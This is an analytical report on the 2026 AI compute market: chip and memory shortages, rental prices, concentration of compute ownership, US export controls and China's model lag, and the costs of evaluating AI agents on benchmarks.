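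Memory is probably still the tightest bottleneck in accelerator production in late 2026. Demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is about twice the supply, and Samsung has already allocated its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the newest type, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). SK Hynix expects the wider memory shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Memory makers benefit when customers believe such forecasts and sign long contracts, so their profits are better evidence of a shortage. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, an 80% margin that would be hard to earn if buyers could go elsewhere.

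High profits would normally lead to a rush of new factories. SK Hynix is spending at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, and South Korea plans to double the country's memory output within five years. But a factory that opens after the boom ends could lose a lot of money. The Korean plan worried some investors for this reason, according to TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* (2026). By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by half since mid-year amid fears of a slowdown in AI spending, which would end the shortage sooner than any new factory could.

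Until then, the shortage also hurts phone and computer makers, which rely on the same factories. Samsung expects worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026. Weaker phone sales free some 3-nanometre wafers for AI chips, another reason to think that logic is less of a constraint than memory. Packaging also remains tight, and TSMC is reportedly considering a price rise of up to 20%. All three steps are close to their limits, so more memory alone would raise output only until wafers or packaging ran out.

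### Nvidia's lead and its challengers

The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing power, so its average chip was about twice as fast as the average chip from the other four. Google came second in units, mostly with TPUs for its own data centres. Huawei, which can't use TSMC because of US export controls and relies on a separate supply chain, made about 6% of the chips sold in 2025.

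Software is one reason for Nvidia's lead. Since 2007, programmers have written code for its GPUs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that code to another company's chips takes skilled work. This protects Nvidia's lead more among smaller customers, because a developer that spends billions of dollars on chips can afford a team to rewrite its software. The largest AI companies have done so.

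Nvidia also sells the connections between its chips, which allow dozens of them to work almost as one processor. This matters a lot for running AI agents, because a large model with a long working history does not fit on a single chip. Epoch's Inference Performance Index uses chip specifications to estimate how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, accounting for memory and connections as well as arithmetic. By mid-2026 the Blackwell family supplied 50% of the world's peak computing power but about 73% of its capacity for agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Google's seventh-generation TPU supplied about 14% of that capacity. But when Epoch tested one Blackwell system, the GB300, on the open model Kimi K3, it ran at about half the speed predicted by the index.

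Nvidia's third advantage is the supply it has reserved, because a rival with an equally good chip would still have to find components that Nvidia has not already bought. According to TrendForce, Nvidia noticed the coming shortage early and booked wafers, packaging, memory and the special glass fibre used in circuit boards, while Google and others failed to secure some key parts in time. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers later rose from $119 billion to $279 billion and then $390 billion over two quarters of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and the latest increase came mainly from multi-year memory contracts.

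Google's TPUs have nevertheless become a serious alternative. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, around 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power grew even more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster and raised the average from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. That quarter's shipments equal roughly an eighth of the world's stock of AI computing power when Epoch first released its sales data.

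Amazon's chip shipments have grown more steadily. Epoch estimates that shipments of its Trainium2 chip rose from 210,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 335,000 in the fourth, an increase of about 17% a quarter. Epoch is less confident in these figures than in those for any other designer, because Amazon discloses little and few analysts cover its chips.

Large buyers have a strong reason to seek alternatives to Nvidia. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so customers paid about four times Nvidia's production costs. Google and Amazon avoid that markup by designing their own chips, though they still pay their partners and the development costs. Google has also begun supplying its TPUs to others. According to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* (2026), Anthropic plans to deploy another 5 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027 and 10 more in 2028,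 and should become Broadcom's largest customer for AI processors in 2027.

Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to double in each of the next two fiscal years, while Nvidia forecasts that its total revenue will grow by about 75% in its fiscal 2028. If both are right, Nvidia will lose share slowly, starting from a large lead. Its data-centre revenue in its latest quarter was $107.6 billion, more than six times the $16.7 billion that Broadcom earned from AI chips in its third quarter. The difference in computing power is smaller than that, because Nvidia charges more per unit of computing power.

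Competition between designers can lower the price of accelerators, but it does little to increase the number that factories can produce. TPUs, Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs all need wafers from TSMC and memory from the same three companies. In the short run, an extra TPU may use components that would otherwise have gone into a GPU.

### How the market rations chips

Factories can't produce many more accelerators within a few months, so a rise in demand first pushes up prices. Rental prices react soonest because cloud companies rent out GPUs by the hour and can change their rates at short notice. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports Ornn Data figures showing that, between January and October 2026, rents rose by 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the older H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January, although chips normally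 lose value as they age.

*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that rents for most GPU models fell in the first quarter and started to recover in April and May. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites another series, from Silicon Data, that also shows higher prices by the summer. More recent figures appear in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026), which covers the cloud company Nebius's new price list, and in two EconoTimes market reports, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

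| Date in 2026 | Measure | H100, per hour | B200, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Silicon Data | just under $2 | just under $5 |
| Early August | Silicon Data | close to $3 | $5.50 to $5.80 |
| From October 1 | Nebius list price | $4.50 | $8.50 |
| Mid-October | Actual transactions | $2.74 | – |
| Mid-October | Median advertised price | $3.53 | – |
| November 28 | Implied market price | – | $9.52 |

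The rows use different methods, so a difference between two rows does not always reflect a price change over time. In one week of October, for example, the median advertised price of an H100 was 29% above the transaction price. But Nebius raised its own H100 price by 17% and its B200 price by 19% in a single step, and those increases do not depend on the choice of index.

The purchase price of a new chip reacts more slowly. Nvidia has been honouring orders at previously agreed prices although its components now cost more, and it expects its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72% as a result. It plans to introduce new prices in its fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027. When a seller keeps its price too low for supply to meet demand, some willing buyers get nothing, and who gets the product depends on something other than price.

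Long contracts and prepayment largely determine who gets capacity. Samsung has signed long-term agreements with ten large customers, covering 60% to 70% of its capacity, and SK Hynix has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity through such agreements. According to Maruccia's *TSMC's 3nm capacity is now reserved for its biggest customers only*, TSMC directs much of its 3-nanometre output to Apple and Nvidia, and may charge customers up to 25% more for capacity beyond their original allocation. Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to supply components for Google's AI systems until 2031, and that Anthropic has secured about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027.

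These contracts also help increase supply. A memory or packaging company takes less risk with a new factory if a customer has promised to buy the output or has paid for part of it. Nvidia has said it may give suppliers prepayments or other financial help. It has made agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026), and is investing billions more in capacity at another packaging company, SPIL.

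Only companies with a lot of money and a reliable forecast of their needs can make such commitments. Everyone else competes for the remaining capacity, usually by renting. A university that needs GPUs for two months is therefore more exposed to the price rises of 2026 than a developer with a five-year contract.

### The price of a calculation

Nvidia's leading chip in 2016, the P100, cost $5,700. Six years later, the H100 cost about six times as much, but it performs about 100 times as much computation, or 17 times as much per dollar. Across all generations since the early 2010s, computation per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years. Some of the improvement came from using less precise numbers, which chips can process faster. Developers have already gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4, so they have little left to gain from reducing precision further.

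A shortage can interrupt this trend for a while. Doubling every two and a half years is an improvement of about 32% a year. H100 rents rose 35% between January and October, which made the same calculation on an H100 more expensive and was enough to cancel a year's improvement.

Switching to a newer chip can still make calculations cheaper. On Nebius' October price list, a B300 costs $9.50 an hour, 76% more than an H200 at $5.40. In Epoch's index, the GB300, a system built around the B300, has eight times the H200's capacity for running agents. If the GB300 rented at the B300's price, a dollar would buy about 4.5 times as much of this work as on an H200. Even at half the predicted speed, as in the Kimi K3 test, a dollar would buy more than twice as much.

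## How does the concentration of chips affect the pace and spread of AI progress?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the "hyperscalers" that run the largest data centres, held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs supplied the equivalent of almost 4 million of these. Companies in mainland China together owned just over 5% of the world's total.

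Every hyperscaler except Meta is also a major cloud company, so other companies use many of these chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, the five best-supplied frontier developers had at the end of 2025. The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres.

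| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rented |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own |
| Google DeepMind | Probably just under half of Google's operating stock of about 4 million | Parent company |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably less than OpenAI | Parent company, some rented |

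The world's chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but not all were running. About 16 million were in operation if a chip takes three months to install, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI therefore had between 20% and 30% of the operating total. The laboratories inside Google and Meta add roughly 15%, and the chips on which cloud companies serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers add at most 5%. Together, these shares probably come to just under half. The rest of the world's compute runs smaller developers' language models, the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements, image and audio generators, and models for biology and robotics.

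A 2026 deal shows how much the ownership of chips can differ from their use. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built a data centre called Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. The deal did not change the ownership figures, because Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the company that provides them. But xAI gave up nearly half of the compute it had at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's compute grew by up to 30%.

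The newsletter Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the deal to xAI's weak position. xAI had too little demand for its models to use the site. Anthropic had so little spare capacity that its service failed often, and its attempts to free up chips had accidentally made its coding product worse at least three times. Renting moved the chips to the developer that could do more with them, so concentrated ownership need not slow progress if owners are willing to rent and tenants can pay.

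### How long can the leading labs outgrow the market?

OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. A company can outgrow the market like this only by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI calculated how long that could last. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

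share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two companies' share would double from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years and reach 84% after five, which Epoch rounds to 80%. It would pass 100% in the sixth year, so the growth has to slow before then. If they started at 15%, the low end of Epoch's estimate, they would have 63% after five years. If all five leading developers started with a combined 40% and grew at the same rate, they would use up the world's supply in a little over three years.

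Spending has kept up with this scenario so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, because newer chips increase the amount a dollar buys and rising rents reduce it.

A leading lab can add chips by outbidding advertisers, smaller developers and other users until there are no more to take from them. After that, its compute can grow only as fast as factories add to the world's stock. For its compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even allowing for better chips. Spending would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. Spending in 2026 is already close to 1% of the world's economic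 output, so Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI itself makes the economy grow dramatically faster.

AI progress would continue even if headroom ran out, because chips already in data centres would keep working, constant spending would still add new ones, and researchers would keep finding better methods. But training compute would grow more slowly. If researchers need experiments to improve their methods, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, those improvements would slow too.

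### Does concentration speed up progress?

Training a frontier model takes a large cluster of closely connected chips, and only a few companies can pay for one. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. It has grown from about 80,000 H100-equivalents to roughly 1.1 million at Colossus 2, the current leader. Many small owners sharing the same number of chips could not have run such large jobs.

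Big buyers also expand the supply of chips, partly because their long contracts encourage suppliers to build new factories. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five hyperscalers will spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure.

These facts are good evidence that concentration produces larger data centres and more chips, but weaker evidence that progress depends on the largest sites. By Kaplan's figures, 60,000 H100s running at a third of their peak speed could train most of Anthropic's 2026 models in a month each. Anthropic had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For a company like Anthropic, the advantage of size probably comes less from one giant training run than from having enough chips to run many experiments and serve paying customers at the same time.

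Having chips is also not enough to lead in AI. Second Thoughts counted five companies in mid-2026 that could spend billions of dollars on a frontier model, but judged that only OpenAI and Anthropic were setting the pace. Both rented most of their chips and had far less compute than Google as a whole.

Critics say that concentration raises prices, reduces the number of approaches to AI and lets suppliers decide who may build it. The evidence is most direct on prices. In May 2026 Epoch AI named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause of that year's rise in GPU rents. But rents rose because of how much the two companies wanted to buy, and a hundred smaller companies with the same total demand would have had much the same effect. Concentration matters more for who bears the increase, which falls mainly on smaller developers without long contracts.

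*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how an early lead can reinforce itself. Access to compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. Anthropic's recent history fits this pattern. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of chips. But Anthropic started with much less compute than OpenAI and still caught up in capability, so a lead in chips does not guarantee a lasting lead in capability.

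Marciniak also argues that concentration narrows research. Groups without industrial-scale compute can study small models and efficient methods but may be unable to reproduce or challenge results on frontier systems, and free credits from cloud companies may steer researchers towards topics that suit the companies' platforms. The argument is plausible, but his article is a narrative review and does not measure how many approaches researchers have dropped. A shortage of chips can also push researchers towards new ideas. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, became famous in January 2025 for getting more out of fewer chips. More than half of the world's compute is still outside the leading labs, and plenty of other work continues there. If the labs do take most of the remaining supply, as in Epoch's calculation, that work will be under much more pressure by 2030.

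The power of suppliers is easier to document. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Marciniak calls this kind of power private governance, because a company's contract terms decide who can use something that many people depend on. He accepts that large companies can also speed up innovation and make advanced tools widely available, but he objects to dependence without transparency or a right of appeal. In Oracle's case, though, a government was behind the decision.

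### Export controls and China's chips

A government can restrict a technology more easily when only a few companies supply it. The US Commerce Department began controlling exports of all advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that complied, and in April 2025 the department required a licence for that too. By September 2026 the United States barred sales of the A100, the H100 and the Blackwell family and considered the H20 and H200 case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. To help Huawei, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying American chips, but it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

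Huawei cannot fill the gap. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that it could not even satisfy demand in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main obstacle. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Epoch expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But by then each gigabyte in an Nvidia system will support nine times as much computing power as one in a Huawei system, up from almost three times now.

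Chinese developers have therefore turned to smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all compute in China at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would outnumber those that China had imported legally or made itself.

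Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. The first method added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each handles. The methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which are reasonably close for an illegal trade, but both have large gaps in their evidence. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips. In the other, journalists found a discrepancy between the chips that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported and those in its data centres. Epoch also assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, but considers anything from 10% to 80%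 possible.

Chinese companies could legally rent American chips abroad in most cases until November 2026. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* calls renting the biggest channel through which they get American chips. It describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, and who planned to fly home with the finished model. ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 rented chips abroad provided about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train frontier models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates a similar share, about 1 million rented H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million, according to the Russian site ServerNews.

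On November 16, the Commerce Department extended the controls to these rentals. A company now needs a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more compute than about 760 H100s provide. The rule exempts systems used only for commercial recommendations, and it does not yet cover data centres inside the United States. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10% of China's rented compute that the rule blocks delays the growth of the country's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so blocking half would delay it by five or six months. How much the rule blocks will depend on enforcement, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain.

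Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes the export controls and argues that selling to China keeps its developers on American technology. 80,000 Hours points out that this position also suits Nvidia's business. The Council on Foreign Relations argues against such sales. It calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

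### One site against another

Estimates of China's total compute depend on guesses about smuggling and renting, but outsiders can see individual data centres from space. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI servers, and three of them showed signs of operation, such as moving fans and water vapour.

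Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, based partly on Huawei's chip sales, that the Horinger campus runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older chips. The estimated total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times that capacity. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The paper projects that the campus will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

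The largest data centre in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and Horinger reached that size in August 2026, so it is about two years behind. But the comparison covers only single sites, and a Chinese company that trains its models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia is not limited by what Huawei can build in Inner Mongolia.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models lag by much less than two years. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, making it the most capable open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures its lag from the date when a closed model on public sale first matched its score on an Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's release. No better open model was available by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.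 The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models in 2026 at four months on its own index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the software nonprofit Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from METR's time horizons. The UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models since 2023, open or closed, have lagged the best American ones by an average of seven months.

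| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight and closed models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

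Three months is therefore at the low end, and it may understate how far Kimi is behind. Raschka's method counts only publicly available models, and American developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz expected the previous version to do better on benchmarks than in practical work, and guessed that it was six months behind, longer than the benchmarks suggested. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the newest version of Artificial Analysis' main index and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

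### Why a large compute gap can mean a small lag

Even a lag of six or seven months looks short, given that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Effective compute grows so fast that a 16-fold disadvantage corresponds to only about a year. If a country has 1/R of the leader's training compute but uses equally good methods, and the leader's effective compute grows g-fold a year, the lag in years is:

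lag = ln R / ln g

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, g is 12, and a 16-fold gap gives a lag of 13 months. If efficiency grows sixfold, g is 24 and the lag is about 10 months. Without progress in methods, g would be 4 and the lag two years. Faster progress in methods thus shortens the lag caused by a given shortage of chips, as long as the methods spread. If American laboratories kept their methods secret, China would lack both the chips and the methods, and the lag would be longer than the formula gives.

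The Institute for Progress also estimates a lag of 13 months from compute alone, but puts the actual lag at six and a half months. It attributes the difference mainly to distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Halving the lag this way has the same effect as having four times as many chips, because the square root of 16 is 4. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

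This shows that large-scale copying was possible, but not that it closed half the gap. The 13-month figure comes from a model and the six-and-a-half-month figure from benchmarks, so an error in either would change the share attributed to distillation. Chinese developers may also have better methods than the calculation assumes, or may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly contributed but accounts for far from all of the gains, many of which he attributes to the model's size of 2.8 trillion parameters.

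Comparing countries' total compute also exaggerates any one developer's disadvantage. A single training run uses a small part of a country's compute, and the rest has to serve customers and run many companies' experiments. China's rented clusters alone have about as much computing power as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. A Chinese laboratory can therefore assemble enough chips to train one competitive model, but it has more trouble running as many experiments or serving as many users as its American rivals.

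The new American restrictions will test these explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to block distillation just as the rental rule takes effect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the block to slow minor updates first, because developers use other models' answers mostly in the later stages of training. He expects the loss of rented chips to delay the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes Chan and reports that the developer Zhipu has already fallen behind schedule with its next model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign compute.

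Anthropic, which competes with these companies, argues that closing both channels could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower figure is close to the 13 months that the formula gives without distillation. With g still at 12, a 24-month lead would require the compute gap to grow from 16-fold to 144-fold, or American laboratories to stop their methods from spreading.

Open-weight models spread less freely than their lag behind the frontier suggests, because running them takes chips. Kimi K3 is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more accelerators for running it. When Mozilla looked at smaller models in September, the best one that fitted on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Artificial Analysis' index, and the best one for a single GPU scored 23 points below. The lag is therefore longer for people who have to run a model on their own hardware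 than the four months Mozilla measured through hosting companies.

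## What does it cost to test a model that is already available?

A tester who pays for a model by the token can estimate the total cost in advance:

cost = tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token + grading + chip-hours × hourly rent

Tokens the model writes cost more than tokens it reads, so testers usually price the two separately. Hidden reasoning counts as written tokens, and *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that it made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of the text that reasoning models generated on benchmarks. Chip-hours matter only when the task itself needs a GPU, such as when the agent has to train a model.

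Grading can be expensive when a second model does it. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a second model marks the results against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face puts grading at $66 per paper with OpenAI's small o3-mini as the judge. With the larger o1, grading would cost about $830, twice the $400 that the agent's attempt cost.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

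The most detailed public accounts of testing costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project based at Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They made 21,730 attempts at individual tasks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. Their logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 per attempt.

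Costs varied widely around that average. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75. The team left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web, a test of 300 tasks on websites, because running it would have cost about $20,000, half as much as the whole project.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used a later version of the same data, in which 242 evaluations cost about $46,000, an average of about $190. Each evaluation was one agent working through one whole benchmark.

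| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of an evaluation | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software bugs) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 |
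| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |

Running a typical 2025 agent once through all seven benchmarks would cost about $790, the sum of the medians. The most expensive agents cost about ten times as much.

The formula leaves out staff time. Before the Princeton team wrote shared software for running benchmarks, setting up a single one could take someone a week, and running the tasks one after another could take several more. Mistakes also cost money. After paying for the customer-service test, the team found that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark and had to discard those results.

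### Repeated runs

Most of these evaluations made only one attempt at each task. Hugging Face calculates that eight attempts per task would raise the cost of the leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000. This would reduce the error due to luck on individual attempts by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. It would not reduce the error from the choice of tasks, because 50 airline requests are a small sample of customer service however often an agent repeats them.

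Repeats also show how reliable an agent is. On τ-bench, the family of tests to which TAU-bench Airline belongs, an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks in a single run may succeed on only 25% of all tasks eight times in a row. If every task had the same 60% chance of success each time, the agent would succeed eight times in a row on only 0.6^8, or 1.7%, of tasks. The agent must therefore be able to do some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally, which a single run can't show. The Princeton team paused its tests of new models to work on reliability.

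Whether a tester can afford eight attempts depends mainly on the cost of one. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports that eight attempts at every task in τ³-Banking, a newer test from the same family, cost $536 to $860 per agent. Its figures imply 97 tasks at roughly $0.70 to $1.10 per attempt. Eight runs of PaperBench, at about $9,500 each, would cost more than $75,000 for one agent.

### Which tests can a tester shorten?

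Static benchmarks are the easiest to shorten. In 2022 Stanford researchers released HELM, which tested 30 language models on 42 sets of questions for roughly $100,000 in total. Yotam Perlitz and colleagues later found they could cut the compute 100- to 200-fold and still rank the models in nearly the same order. A method called tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU, an exam for language models, from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated scores to within about 2%.

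Testing a model on a small part of a benchmark works because many of the questions measure nearly the same ability, so one can stand in for a large group. For a model that answers 70% correctly, a random sample of 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. tinyBenchmarks improves on random sampling by choosing questions that represent the rest. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones.

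Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut, since they contain dozens or hundreds instead of thousands. Success on one task is also a poor predictor of success on another. In Ndzomga's data, the average correlation between two tasks on the same benchmark was between 0.03 and 0.30, where 1 would mean that exactly the same agents succeeded on both.

Ndzomga's solution is to keep only the tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. If an agent has probability p of solving a task, the information the task gives about the agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.09 at p = 0.9, so tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails contribute little to a ranking. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which cuts the cost of an evaluation by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3 if all tasks cost the same. Hugging Face gives a similar range for the reduction,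 a factor of 2 to 3.5.

The shortened tests preserved rankings much better than scores. When Ndzomga tried the best selection method for each benchmark on agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, it still put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. But the predicted scores explained only 65% of the variation in the real ones, compared with 90% in the easiest setting. A shortened test is therefore good enough to check which of two agents is better, but not a claim like Anthropic's 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

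Ndzomga argues that rankings are better to measure than absolute scores, because many agent benchmarks have flaws that distort the scores. Rankings are reasonable for someone choosing a product, but they don't show whether a model can do a particular kind of work at all.

Before the filter can save any money, testers have to run five to ten agents on the full benchmark to find out which tasks are of medium difficulty, and about fifteen for stable results. On SciCode, only four of the 65 tasks qualified, too few to use. A large jump in capability can also turn medium tasks into easy ones, so the method is least dependable for a model far better than its predecessors, which is often the model testers most want to check.

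### Tests that include training

Some tests require the tester or the agent to train a model, and there are hardly any general ways to shorten these tests. The Well is a collection of 16 datasets of simulated physics, from fluid flow to supernova explosions. Researchers use it to compare designs for neural networks that predict how physical systems change. They train each design five times on every dataset, each time with a different learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network. Each run takes 12 hours on one H100, so one design needs 80 runs and 960 H100-hours, and a comparison of four designs needs 3,840 H100-hours.

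Using fewer test questions would save almost no compute here, because nearly all of it goes into training. If the researchers stopped training early, they would be testing a different, less trained network. If they tried fewer learning rates, a good design might do badly only because none of those rates suited it. With fewer datasets, they would learn nothing about the physics they left out.

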